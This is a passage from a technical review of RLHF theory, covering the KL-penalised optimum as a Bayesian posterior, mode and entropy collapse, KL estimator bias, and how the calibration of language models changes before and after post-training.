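Korbak and colleagues interpret the formula as Bayes' rule, with the reference model as the prior, exp(r/β) as the evidence, and the target as the posterior.

Filtering samples from the reference model can also produce the target distribution. Suppose a developer draws 1,000 texts from the toy reference model, keeps every A1 and keeps one in four of the others. About 300 copies of A1, 75 of A2, 90 of B1 and 10 of B2 remain. Their shares of the remaining 475 texts, 0.632, 0.158, 0.189 and 0.021, are the target probabilities. At the optimum, a sequence probability therefore still describes a frequency, but in an imaginary filtered corpus instead of human text.

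Developers choose β, which determines how strict the filter is. Halving β squares every factor exp(r/β), as if a Bayesian had counted the same evidence twice. The objective includes no test of whether that much confidence is justified, so the probabilities need not be calibrated, even though the distribution can be called a posterior.

Korbak and colleagues see the main benefit of this view as separating two decisions. Developers first define the distribution they want, then choose how to approximate it. A poor result can come from a badly chosen target or from a poor approximation to a good one. Filtering a model's outputs can reach the same target without reinforcement learning or any change to the model.

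They argue that reinforcement learning is the wrong formal frame for fine-tuning language models. They say that maximising reward without a KL penalty leads to degenerate models, while some methods that minimise a divergence from a target distribution work well without being equivalent to reinforcement learning. They conclude that the divergence, rather than reward maximisation, explains RLHF's success. One can still describe RLHF as maximising a modified reward, r(y) + β log [π_ref(y) / π(y)], but this reward changes with the policy and seems unmotivated unless one already has the target distribution in mind. Korbak's doctoral thesis, *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), adds that distribution matching is strictly more general than RLHF.

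The mathematics supports Korbak and colleagues' account of the penalised objective. Their empirical argument is weaker now, because developers have since trained capable reasoning models with no KL penalty. The collapse they describe is a property of the theoretical optimum, and those runs usually stop well before reaching it. When a checker gives every correct solution the same reward, many solutions also share the highest reward, so even the optimum need not collapse to a single one.

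They acknowledge that the Bayesian account doesn't explain why average reward grew roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence during training in experiments by Bai and colleagues. The account also gives little guidance on practical choices such as the value of β.

### When the target itself is narrow

Dividing the target probabilities of two texts cancels Z and gives a formula for how they compare:

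log [π*(y₁) / π*(y₂)] = log [π_ref(y₁) / π_ref(y₂)] + [r(y₁) − r(y₂)] / β

Under the Bradley–Terry model, a reward gap of 1 between two texts means that people prefer the better one 73% of the time, which is odds of 2.7 to 1. With β = 0.1, the target distribution multiplies the odds between the two texts by the tenth power of those rater odds, which is e^10, or about 22,000. A moderate preference among raters can therefore become a near-certainty in the policy.

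RLHF can make a calibrated model overconfident even when the reward and the optimisation contain no mistakes. Suppose the reference model answers A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, and these are also the chances that each answer is right. If the reward for an answer equals its chance of being right, the reward gap is 0.4. At β = 0.1, the target odds are 7/3 × e^4, or about 127 to 1, which gives A a probability of 99.2%. At β = 1, A gets 78%.

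If two texts have equal rewards, the ratio of their probabilities is the same in the target distribution as in the reference model, whatever the value of β. For example, if two correct proofs get the same reward and one is nine times as probable as the other under the reference model, it is also nine times as probable under the target distribution.

RLHF can raise entropy as well as lower it. If the factor of 4 applied to B2, the rarest text in the toy model, instead of A1, B2's probability would rise from 0.04 to 0.143, and the entropy of the target would be 1.349, up from 1.219. According to *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025), when rewards are one or zero, rewarding responses that are already likely generally makes a policy more peaked, while rewarding unlikely ones flattens it.

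In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) use the ratio formula to argue that developers often ask for a narrow range of outputs without realising it. They define a target as multimodal if every high-reward output has a high probability, and find that common settings produce targets that aren't multimodal. When rewards differ, a small β concentrates probability on the best output. At β = 0.001, which they describe as common, a reward gap of 0.1 makes the better of two otherwise equal outputs more than 10^43 times as likely as the other. With equal rewards, the target never makes a rare correct output more likely than a common one.

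A policy can favour the rarer of two outputs only if that output's extra reward exceeds β times the log of the ratio of their reference probabilities. In the toy model at β = 0.1, B2 would need 0.1 × log 9 = 0.22 more reward than B1 to match its probability. GX-Chen and colleagues tested this rule in a small simulation where a common output had a reward of 0.75 and a rarer one had a reward of 1. By the formula, the preference should switch at β ≈ 0.132, and in the simulation it switched between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10.

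They also trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, to write either 1 or 2 at random, with a reward of one for either number in the right format. Across a range of β values, all but one of the runs with an ordinary KL penalty ended up writing only one of the numbers. Most settled on 1, which the base model was already more likely to write.

This result is more extreme than the formula predicts. The two numbers earn equal rewards, so the target keeps the reference model's ratio between them. Unless the reference model already chose 1 almost every time, a model that writes only 1 is less varied than the target. The experiment is good evidence that ordinary training reduces variety, but weaker evidence that the target causes the reduction.

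#### Does the penalty preserve diversity?

Korbak and colleagues credit the KL penalty with preserving the fluency and diversity of the original model. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) makes the stronger claim that the penalty prevents mode collapse, based on a proof that the penalised optimum gives every output a nonzero probability if the reference model does. The proof is correct, but a nonzero probability can be as small as 10^-43, and an output with that probability would never appear in practice.

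*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) more accurately describes the KL penalty as opposing the pressure to collapse that comes from maximising average reward. Developers have to tune the penalty's strength.

Much of the disagreement is about the standard of comparison. Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville (2026), in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity*, start from the same formula as GX-Chen and colleagues, but see an advantage in equally correct outputs keeping their relative probabilities. In their simulation, a policy chooses among 100 actions, and two separate groups of actions earn the same reward. The starting policy slightly favours one group. GRPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, kept both groups at every positive β they tried.

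Among equally rewarded texts, the target is as varied as the reference model. It can still be much narrower than a uniform distribution over all good texts, because the reference model was already narrow. The title of GX-Chen and colleagues' paper is fair when rewards are unequal and β is small. It is less accurate when rewards are equal, because the target then keeps the reference model's relative probabilities.

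#### The direction of the KL penalty

Some researchers attribute the loss of diversity to the form of the penalty. The standard penalty is a reverse KL divergence, which averages over the policy's own texts and which textbooks often call "mode-seeking". *Unlocking Reasoning Capabilities in LLMs via Reinforcement Learning Exploration* (2025) argues that it confines the policy to outputs that the base model already favours, and proposes a forward KL penalty instead. In *The Choice of Divergence*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) also consider the choice of divergence an important but neglected factor in the loss of diversity.

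GX-Chen and colleagues reply that the textbook description applies to models too simple to match their target. A single bell curve fitted to two peaks has to cover one peak or stretch across both, and the direction of the divergence determines which. A large language model is flexible enough to represent both peaks, and if it matches its target exactly, the divergence is zero in either direction.

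Changing the penalty does change the target, however. With a forward KL penalty, the optimum is

π*(y) = β · π_ref(y) / (Λ − r(y))

where Λ is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Texts with equal rewards still get equal multipliers, so a forward penalty doesn't help a rare correct text catch up with a common one.

The difference is large when rewards are unequal. Suppose both B texts in the toy model are correct and earn a reward of 1, both A texts are wrong and earn 0, and β = 0.1. The standard penalty multiplies the odds of a correct text against a wrong one by about 22,000. The forward penalty multiplies them by about 25, leaving the wrong texts with a combined probability of 5.8%. The direction of the penalty therefore affects how strongly a policy favours better texts, but not how it divides probability among equally good ones.

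### Why training misses the target

The formula for π* and DPO's rule for inferring rewards from log ratios both assume perfect optimisation. In practice, as Nicolicioiu and colleagues note, developers rarely train models to convergence, so a policy usually stays fairly close to its starting point even without a penalty. Its log ratios then reflect both the rewards and how far training has gone.

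Training code sometimes doesn't optimize the stated objective. Computing the KL divergence exactly would require a sum over every possible text, so the code estimates it from samples. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) shows that an estimator can give the right divergence on average and still update the model in the wrong direction.

The simplest estimator of the KL penalty is the log ratio of policy to reference probability. Subtracting it from the reward works as intended. If it is put directly into the training loss instead, the penalty has no systematic effect, because its gradient averages to zero when probabilities must add up to one. GRPO's standard implementation puts a different estimator in the loss, and its gradient is also biased. GX-Chen and colleagues mention that it may accidentally amount to a forward KL penalty.

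Shah and colleagues compared four versions of the KL penalty by training Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems. Only the version that subtracted the simple estimator from the reward gave an unbiased gradient, and the model it produced did better on both mathematics and unfamiliar science questions. Two of the three biased versions made training unstable or caused it to collapse, while the third, GRPO's, remained stable. Knowing that a paper used a KL penalty with a certain β is therefore not enough to tell which distribution its training aimed at.

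#### An ideal step and an ordinary one

Huang and colleagues study a single ideal update that raises the average reward while a KL penalty keeps the new policy close to the current one. They prove that the update multiplies the probabilities of all responses with the same reward by the same factor. In the toy model with both B texts correct and a forward penalty with β = 1, the update multiplies the probability of each B text by 1.58 and that of each A text by 0.61. The total probability of a correct text rises from 0.40 to 0.63, and B1 remains nine times as likely as B2.

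If every step were like this, training with rewards of one and zero would change only the model's accuracy. The relative probabilities among the correct texts would stay the same, as would those among the wrong texts. Tan and Hong show that the remaining distance to the target on such an idealised path depends only on the current accuracy and the target accuracy.

An ordinary gradient step behaves differently, even when it is free of noise. Suppose each of the four texts has its own logit. The gradient of the average reward with respect to a text's logit is

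π(y) · (r(y) − average reward)

The average reward is 0.40. With a step size of 1, B1's logit rises by 0.36 × 0.60 = 0.216 and B2's by 0.04 × 0.60 = 0.024. Both texts are correct, but B1 goes from 9 times to 10.9 times as likely as B2. B1 gains more because the policy produces it more often. A KL penalty would restore the ratio if training continued to the optimum, but without one nothing reverses the change.

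A real network has no separate logit for each text, so the sizes of these changes are only illustrative. But the toy calculation shows how a policy can lose variety even though its objective doesn't require it.

#### Sampling noise

Training also estimates each gradient from a limited number of outputs, and the effect of the resulting errors on entropy does not cancel out over time.

A model that outputs heads or tails with equal probability has an entropy of 0.693 nats. If noise is equally likely to move the probability of heads to 0.6 or to 0.4, the average probability is still 0.5, but the entropy falls to 0.673 nats in both cases.

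Huang and colleagues isolate this effect by having a model repeatedly write responses and then train on them. Every response gets the same reward, so there is nothing to learn and the average update is zero. They prove that the expected entropy still falls whenever the updates vary, provided that entropy is concave along the path of each update. A single step can raise the entropy, for example if the model samples several unlikely responses, but over many steps the decreases outweigh the increases.

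In a simple version of this process, a model starts by giving two equally good answers equally often, and in each round it is refitted to match exactly the answer frequencies in ten of its own samples. The chance that two of its answers differ starts at 0.50 and shrinks by a tenth per round on average, to about 0.06 after 20 rounds. Chance alone determines which answer the model comes to favor.

Huang and colleagues tested whether entropy falls simply because likely responses are sampled, and so reinforced, more often. They gave every response a reward of −1, so that training pushes down likely responses more often. This should raise entropy if frequent sampling were the only cause. Their theory still predicts a fall on average, through rare but large drops, and they observed such drops.

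They also found that entropy fell less in ordinary reinforcement learning when the algorithm reduced noise with standard techniques, such as comparing each reward with the average for its prompt. The runs reached similar rewards on the training problems. This is evidence that noise contributes to the loss of entropy, but it doesn't show how much of the loss in a large training run comes from noise.

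*Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) reports a related effect in a very small transformer that learned to find paths through a graph of 100 points. Without a KL penalty, the variety of its paths kept shrinking after it reached 100% accuracy on the training problems. By then, every path it produced earned the same reward, so the model was in effect training on its own samples, as in Huang and colleagues' procedure. Adding a KL penalty preserved variety but sometimes reduced accuracy.

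### Entropy collapse during training

Entropy can fall quickly in large reasoning models. In *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained 11 open models from four families with three reinforcement learning algorithms and no KL penalty. In the first 200 gradient steps, about a twelfth of the training, entropy fell by 73% and the models made 76% of their eventual performance gains. Entropy then continued to fall towards zero.

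Entropy H and the score R on held-out problems followed a simple curve:

R = −a · e^H + b

The constants a and b depend on the model and the data. After fitting them to the first 36 steps, Cui and colleagues could predict the scores over the next 200 steps with an error of about 1%. The curve implies a maximum score of b − a, which a model reaches when its entropy falls to zero. Cui and colleagues conclude that models gain performance by losing entropy.

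Their explanation is based on the advantage, which is how much better an output did than expected. Entropy falls when outputs that are already likely have a high advantage, because training makes them even more likely, and it rises when a rare output has a high advantage. Cui and colleagues measured the covariance between probability and advantage during training and found that it stayed mostly positive, as one would expect if models succeed mainly with solutions to which they already assign high probability.

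Some of this fall in entropy is harmless. Huang and colleagues split a policy's entropy into three parts:

H = h(ρ) + ρ · H_correct + (1 − ρ) · H_wrong

Here ρ is the accuracy, h(ρ) is the entropy of whether an answer is right or wrong, and the other two terms measure the variety among correct answers and among wrong answers. In their experiments with Qwen3-1.7B-Base on mathematics problems, wrong answers usually had several times the entropy of correct ones. A model that learns to make fewer mistakes therefore loses entropy even if its correct solutions remain as varied as before.

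In the toy model with both B texts correct, raising the accuracy from 0.4 to 0.9 lowers the entropy from 1.219 to 0.687 without changing the ratio between B1 and B2. Huang and colleagues suggest that this effect accounts for part of the link between entropy and accuracy that Cui and colleagues found. It can't explain a loss of variety among the correct answers, which they try to prevent with a modified KL penalty.

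The trade-off between entropy and performance also depends on the training algorithm, so the curve describes only ordinary training. In verl's *Recipe* (2025), a guide to reproducing the experiments with an open training library, Cui and colleagues report on a method that applies a KL penalty only to the few tokens that contribute most to the fall in entropy. With Qwen2.5-32B, the method kept entropy more than ten times higher than the level at which ordinary GRPO's entropy settled. Its average score on seven mathematics benchmarks was 52.2, against 45.8 for GRPO.

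Clipping, which many algorithms use to keep updates small, can also affect entropy. It ignores further changes to a token's probability once that probability has moved too far in one direction. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) analyses training with random rewards, which contain no information about which outputs are good. It proves that, under certain conditions, the limit on increases lowers entropy and the limit on decreases raises it. Two developers who use the same reward, reference model and β but different clipping limits can therefore end up with differently spread probabilities.

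## Calibration of answers before and after RLHF

RLHF can make a policy far more certain than its reference model, but we can't work out from theory alone how far this has moved real models' answer probabilities from how often those answers are right. Researchers first measured this on multiple-choice questions, where the answer is a single token, such as "B", and one pass through the network gives its exact probability.

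### Answers of one token

The best-known measurement is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI used a subset of MMLU, a benchmark of four-option questions in 57 subjects, and recorded the probability that GPT-4 gave to each of the letters A, B, C and D. The ECE was 0.007 for the pretrained model and 0.074 for the post-trained model, about ten times as high. Post-training included reinforcement learning with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), but the comparison covers all of post-training, so it can't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

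An ECE of 0.074 looks small partly because the probability of each of the four answer letters counts as a forecast. Suppose a model always puts all its probability on one letter and is right 80% of the time. A quarter of its forecasts are 1, which is 0.20 too high. The other three quarters are 0, although each of those letters is right 6.7% of the time. The ECE is 0.25 × 0.20 + 0.75 × 0.067 = 0.10. If only the chosen letter counted, it would be 0.20.

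If a model always gives one letter a probability of 1, its four-letter ECE is therefore half its error rate. GPT-4 answered 85.5% of the English MMLU questions correctly, and such a model with the same accuracy would have an ECE of about 0.073. If GPT-4's accuracy on the subset was similar and the bins had the usual weights, post-trained GPT-4 was nearly as miscalibrated as that model.

The pretrained model's good calibration matched earlier results. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) tested Anthropic base models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters. The largest were well calibrated on a wide range of multiple-choice questions, even TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions. Calibration improved with model size and with solved examples in the prompt.

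Good calibration also depended on the prompt's format. The prompt had to list the options with letters so that the model chose between single tokens. Without the list, "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president" would split the probability of the same answer. When Kadavath and colleagues replaced the last option with "none of the above", even the largest model gave it too little probability, and both accuracy and calibration got worse. A base model's good calibration therefore applies to a certain kind of prompt, and a poor result after RLHF could be partly due to a prompt that doesn't suit the new model well.

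In a quick additional experiment, Kadavath and colleagues tested RLHF policies trained from the same base models to be helpful and harmless. The policies looked very miscalibrated, but dividing their logits by a single temperature of 2.5 removed most of the miscalibration on three evaluations. They took this as a sign that good calibration can survive some forms of fine-tuning, but warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort the probabilities in ways that no temperature can correct.

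### How sharpening affects one token and ten

Dividing logits by 2.5 raises each probability to the power 1/2.5 and rescales the results to add up to one. If this restores calibrated probabilities, RLHF must have done roughly the reverse and raised them to the power 2.5. For two options with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, the first becomes

0.7^2.5 / (0.7^2.5 + 0.3^2.5) = 0.410 / (0.410 + 0.049) = 0.89

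The options stay in the same order, and anyone who knows the exponent can recover 0.7 from 0.89. On questions like these, the policy's probabilities still reflect the base model's confidence, but on a different scale.

In a longer text, this distortion multiplies across tokens. The table shows the probability of a text whose tokens each had a probability of 0.7 before sharpening.

| Tokens in the text | Before | After | Increase |
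|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.89 | 1.3 times |
| 10 | 0.028 | 0.32 | 11 times |
| 100 | 3.2 × 10^-16 | 1.2 × 10^-5 | 36 billion times |

The added probability comes from other texts. If each of the ten positions offers the same two options, there are 1,024 possible texts, and the one with the less likely option at every position becomes about 29,000 times rarer. A distortion that looks modest on a multiple-choice test can therefore make one long answer dominate hundreds of alternatives.

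The formula for the RLHF optimum suggests why a single temperature could work for one-token answers. Suppose that two options have probabilities p and 1 − p under the reference model, that these are also their chances of being right, and that the reward for an option equals that chance. The target's log odds are then

log [p / (1 − p)] + (2p − 1) / β

When p is not too close to 0 or 1, 2p − 1 is roughly half of log [p / (1 − p)]. Adding the reward term therefore multiplies the log odds by about 1 + 1/(2β), as a change of temperature would. With β = 1/3, the multiplier is 2.5, and a probability of 0.7 becomes 0.886 under the exact formula and 0.893 under the approximation. Rewards that depend on tone, length or flattery have no such relation to p, and a single temperature could not correct for them.

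Even perfect sharpening is harder to undo when answers have several tokens, because RLHF's target applies to whole texts while a temperature acts on one token at a time. If training raised the four sequence probabilities of the toy model to the power 2.5, B1 would go from 0.36 to 0.44. Sampling the result at a temperature of 2.5 would lower B1 only to 0.43. The temperature doesn't restore the original value because the first token's probability is a sum over all the texts that begin with it, and raising each text's probability to a power before summing gives a different result from raising the sum to that power.

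### Which stage of training does the damage

Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*, measured calibration after each stage of training and found that supervised fine-tuning generally made it worse. They started from LLaMA-7B, an open base model, and used three tasks: predicting the next token of ordinary text, predicting the first token of a name in a Wikipedia passage, and answering MMLU questions. In almost every setting, calibration kept getting worse with more passes through the fine-tuning data. When they then trained the model with PPO for three more passes, they found that calibration did not get significantly worse.

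The reinforcement learning in this experiment was light. To save computing power, Zhu and colleagues ran PPO with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. Their fine-tuning experiments show that LoRA protects calibration. Extra passes with LoRA often changed the ECE by only about 0.001, while ordinary fine-tuning visibly worsened calibration. PPO also began from a model that was already miscalibrated, and its reward model learned from rankings by GPT-4 instead of people. The result is good evidence that light reinforcement learning can leave calibration unchanged, but it gives little evidence of how the heavier training used for commercial assistants affects it.

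Supervised fine-tuning can harm calibration even though it uses log loss, a proper scoring rule, because log loss rewards accurate forecasts of the fine-tuning texts only. A model that sees a small set of texts several times can become more confident than its accuracy on new text justifies. In the same paper, models pretrained for longer on a large and varied collection of texts became better calibrated on facts and exam questions, apart from a possible sign of overfitting at the last checkpoint.

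Calibration also depended on the fine-tuning data. It was worst with Alpaca, a set of instructions and responses that an OpenAI model had generated from 175 examples. An equally large sample of conversations written by volunteers harmed calibration less, and after one pass the model trained on it was better calibrated on MMLU than LLaMA. Zhu and colleagues suspect this is because the volunteers' writing was more varied, though they describe this as mostly intuition. Another possible explanation is that text from a language model is more predictable than human text, so a model that learns to predict it well becomes more certain.

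The more recent *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) separates the effect of post-training from that of the chat format. An assistant's input is normally a conversation with special markers that show who wrote what, whereas a base model's input is plain text. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues gave post-trained models MMLU questions in both formats. The table shows the ECE of six pairs of models.

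| Model | Base | Post-trained, plain text | Post-trained, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |
| Average | 0.062 | 0.193 | 0.220 |

Most of the increase appears even without the chat format, so an unfamiliar prompt can't account for it. Accuracy also rose, by an average of 3.7 percentage points in plain text and another 1.1 in the chat format. Within each family, the larger model ended up better calibrated, but the families differ greatly. Their developers used different post-training methods, and the experiment can't show which methods mattered.

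These figures are not comparable with GPT-4's. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues describe their ECE as covering all four letters, but the 0.42 they report for Gemma 3 4B in the chat format fits a calculation that counts only the chosen letter. The model was right on 58% of questions, and a model that was always certain at that accuracy would have an ECE of 0.21 over all four letters and 0.42 over the chosen letter alone. The reported value therefore means that Gemma was almost always close to certain.

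They trace part of the chat format's effect to what they call ownership bias. They asked each model whether a proposed answer to a question was correct, placing the same answer in either the assistant's turn or the user's. The models gave "true" a probability 15.8 percentage points higher, on average, when the answer appeared as their own. Kadavath and colleagues had already noticed that base models rate their own samples as unusually plausible, but base models have no markers showing who wrote an answer. When asked about correctness, post-trained models were still worse calibrated overall than base models, including when they stated their confidence in words.

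The models in this comparison date from 2024 and 2025. This kind of test requires both the base and RLHF versions of a model, and normally only the developer of a closed model has its base version.

The four studies differ in what happened between their two measurements:

| Study | Model | Training between the measurements | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4 | All of post-training, including PPO | ECE rose from 0.007 to 0.074 |
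| Kadavath and colleagues | Anthropic models of up to 52 billion parameters | RLHF for helpfulness and harmlessness | Large error, mostly removed by one temperature |
| Zhu and colleagues | LLaMA-7B | Supervised fine-tuning, then PPO with LoRA | Fine-tuning did harm, PPO added little |
| Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues | Six open models | All of post-training | Average ECE rose from 0.062 to 0.220 |

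Only Zhu and colleagues measured reinforcement learning separately, and their result was the mildest. The other results don't contradict theirs, since supervised fine-tuning could account for part of every increase. The multiple-choice evidence therefore supports a firm conclusion about post-training as a whole but a much weaker one about RLHF.

The way developers score models also encourages overconfidence. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer. A guess with a 20% chance of being right then earns 0.2 points on average, while "I don't know" earns none, so training for such scores favours guessing, regardless of the training algorithm.

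### Measuring confidence in longer answers

For open questions, where the same answer can have many wordings, Nakkiran and colleagues group responses with a collapsing function B, which takes a question and a response and returns the answer that the response expresses. The probability of an answer k is then

P(k | x) = ∑ p(y | x), over all y with B(x, y) = k

The semantic confidence is the largest of these probabilities, and semantic calibration means that it matches how often the most probable answer is right.

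Adding up the probabilities of all possible texts is infeasible, so Nakkiran and colleagues drew 50 responses to each question at temperature 1 and used the share that gave the most common answer as the model's confidence. For short mathematical answers, a simple program extracted the final result. For other answers in full sentences, a separate language model extracted a short answer. It also identified which answers to factual questions meant the same thing.

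Both parts of the procedure can introduce errors. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) warns that grouping answers by meaning can go wrong, and recommends judging longer responses claim by claim. Taking the largest share in a finite sample also overstates confidence slightly. If a model is evenly split between two answers, the more common one will make up about 56% of 50 samples on average. This bias is too small to explain large differences between models, and it affects base models too.

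### Why a base model might be semantically calibrated

Pretraining never scores a model on the meaning of its answers, so semantic calibration needs an explanation. Nakkiran and colleagues begin theirs with what miscalibration would imply. If a base model has a semantic confidence of 0.7 on a group of questions but is right only 60% of the time, it could lower its log loss by giving less probability to every text that expresses its most probable answer. Moving the confidence from 0.7 to 0.6 changes the odds from 7:3 to 3:2, so the weight of each of those texts should be multiplied by 9/14, or about 0.643, before all the probabilities are rescaled.

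They prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense if and only if no correction based only on its semantic confidence would lower its log loss. Błasiok and colleagues had found the same equivalence for ordinary forecasts.

The next assumption is that pretraining finds any correction that is easy to learn. This is weaker than assuming that the model is optimal overall, and related theory gives it some support. If a small network can represent a correction, the network with the lowest loss among somewhat larger networks would gain nothing from it. But this theorem is about the best network of a given size, and does not guarantee that training finds that network.

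It remains to ask when the correction is easy for a model that writes one token at a time. Suppose the question is what the capital of Australia is, and let g be the chance that a response goes on to name Canberra, given how it begins. To multiply the weight of every Canberra response by 0.643, the model has to multiply the probability of each first token by 1 − g + 0.643g and then rescale:

| First token | Old probability | g | Multiplier | New probability |
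|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Canberra" | 0.40 | 1.0 | 0.643 | 0.343 |
| "The" | 0.50 | 0.6 | 0.786 | 0.524 |
| "Sydney" | 0.10 | 0.0 | 1.000 | 0.133 |

After "The", the probability that the model goes on to name Canberra falls from 0.6 to 0.491. The total probability of Canberra is then 0.343 + 0.524 × 0.491 = 0.60, as intended. The calculation is the same as for the token probabilities at the RLHF optimum, with 0.643 in place of exp(r/β).

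As the middle row shows, the network can choose the right multiplier for "The" only if it can already predict that 60% of its responses with this opening will name Canberra. It doesn't need to predict whether Canberra is correct. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that if a network can compute g at every point, a small addition to the network is enough to make the correction. They conclude that a base model should be calibrated whenever it can predict the distribution of its own answers from the question alone.

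The argument applies only to training with log loss and to questions that resemble the training data. It gives no reason to expect calibration after RLHF, DPO or reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, but doesn't rule it out. Nakkiran and colleagues name TruthfulQA as a likely exception because its questions target common misconceptions. Kadavath and colleagues nevertheless found that their largest models were well calibrated on TruthfulQA, in a format that showed the possible answers.

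### Results before and after post-training

Nakkiran and colleagues tested the theory in more than 650 evaluations of Qwen, Gemini, Mistral and Llama-family models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. They used four datasets. GSM8K contains grade-school math word problems, and OpenMathInstruct-2 consists mainly of competition math problems. TriviaQA and SimpleQA contain factual questions, and those in SimpleQA were chosen because they were hard for GPT models. In each prompt, the researchers included five solved examples and asked for a short answer, a full sentence or, for math, step-by-step reasoning.

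Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly. They were as well calibrated in full sentences as in single words, as the theory predicts, since the wording shouldn't matter if the model can predict which answer it will give. Size made little difference, and even some models with under a billion parameters were well calibrated. But on multiple-choice questions, Kadavath and colleagues and Zhu and colleagues found that larger base models were generally better calibrated. Evidently, a small model's calibration can depend on the kind of question.

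Many of the post-trained models were miscalibrated, usually through overconfidence. The most informative evidence about the cause comes from three versions of Mistral-7B: the base model, one with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), and one with SFT followed by DPO. The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, while the other two were better calibrated. This fits the theory, which predicts good calibration only for the versions without DPO.

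This result suggests that preference training is the main source of miscalibration, whereas the LLaMA experiment of Zhu and colleagues suggested that it was supervised fine-tuning. The difference in data probably matters, since they found that fine-tuning on varied conversations did much less harm than fine-tuning on Alpaca. DPO also updated all of the Mistral model's weights, without LoRA to limit the change. The Mistral comparison is therefore better evidence about full-strength preference training, but it covers only one model family and only DPO. A policy trained with PPO could behave differently, even though both methods have the same optimum.

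Work on other models is still limited. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (2026) describes the calibration of semantic confidence measures as underexplored, because earlier research mostly tested whether they separate right answers from wrong ones.

### Step-by-step reasoning

Base models can lose their calibration without any post-training. Nakkiran and colleagues found that base models were calibrated on mathematics problems when they answered immediately, but became underconfident on the same datasets when asked to reason before answering.

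Suppose that 30 of a model's 50 solutions to a problem give the answer 42 and the other 20 give various wrong answers. The semantic confidence in 42 is 0.6. But if independent mistakes rarely agree, the most common answer will be right on almost every problem of this kind, so a confidence of 0.6 corresponds to an accuracy close to 1. Sharpening would improve calibration in this case by raising the confidence closer to the accuracy.

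According to the theory, pretraining doesn't fix this underconfidence because the correction is hard to learn. Reasoning is useful because it lets the model reach answers it could not have produced immediately, so the model can't predict at the first token which answers its solutions will reach.

Nakkiran and colleagues checked this explanation by training small LoRA additions to five Qwen2.5 base models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Each addition had to produce the distribution of final answers that the original model would give to a GSM8K question. The original model tended to be well calibrated when the addition succeeded, but calibration was poor when it failed, which happened mainly with step-by-step reasoning. The test doesn't require correct answers, so it could in principle detect miscalibration on questions nobody has solved. It covers only 15 combinations of model and response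 style on a single dataset.

Kadavath and colleagues had earlier trained models to predict whether they would answer a question correctly. The predictions were well calibrated on trivia questions like those in the training set, but often poor on other tasks. A model's ability to predict whether it will answer correctly evidently depends on the subject, which fits the idea that semantic calibration should vary with the kind of question.

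Post-trained models that reasoned step by step were underconfident on GSM8K and overconfident on the harder OpenMathInstruct-2 problems. If we compared a base model that answers at once with an assistant that reasons first, we would therefore attribute some of the effect of reasoning to RLHF.

Reasoning before answering also changes what the probability of an answer token means. Suppose 70% of a model's solutions conclude that the answer is B, and after each of these the model writes "B" with probability 0.99. The 0.99 measures only how reliably the final letter matches the reasoning above it. Estimating the 70% requires sampling many complete solutions.

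*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) tested models from several families on mathematics benchmarks and found ECEs above 0.3, with high confidence in many wrong answers. Confidence and overconfidence both rose further during reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Nakkiran and colleagues, by contrast, saw underconfidence in base models. These results may not conflict, because an ECE depends on how researchers define confidence and which answer they score. A majority vote over 50 solutions is right more often than a single solution, so the same model can look underconfident when judged by the vote and overconfident when judged by single solutions.

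### Paraphrased questions

If a model's confidence reflects what it has learned, rewording a question should not change that confidence much. In *Mapping from Meaning*, Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025) compared Llama 2 7B with its RLHF-trained chat version on 1,000 questions each from TriviaQA and Natural Questions. They drew 12 answers per question, either all from one wording or spread over several paraphrases, and measured uncertainty by how much the answers varied.

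They scored this measure by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen right one. A useless measure scores 50% and a perfect one 100%. Cox and colleagues call this calibration, but it tests only the ranking of answers, so halving every confidence would ruin a model's calibration and leave its AUROC unchanged.

| Model and dataset | One wording | Six wordings |
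|---|---|---|
| Base, TriviaQA | 87.5 | 88.1 |
| Chat, TriviaQA | 79.2 | 83.6 |
| Base, Natural Questions | 77.8 | 77.9 |
| Chat, Natural Questions | 68.1 | 73.1 |

The chat model's uncertainty predicted its mistakes less well, and paraphrasing recovered at most about half of the difference. Cox and colleagues interpret this as overfitting, meaning that after post-training the model responds more to a question's exact words and less to its meaning.

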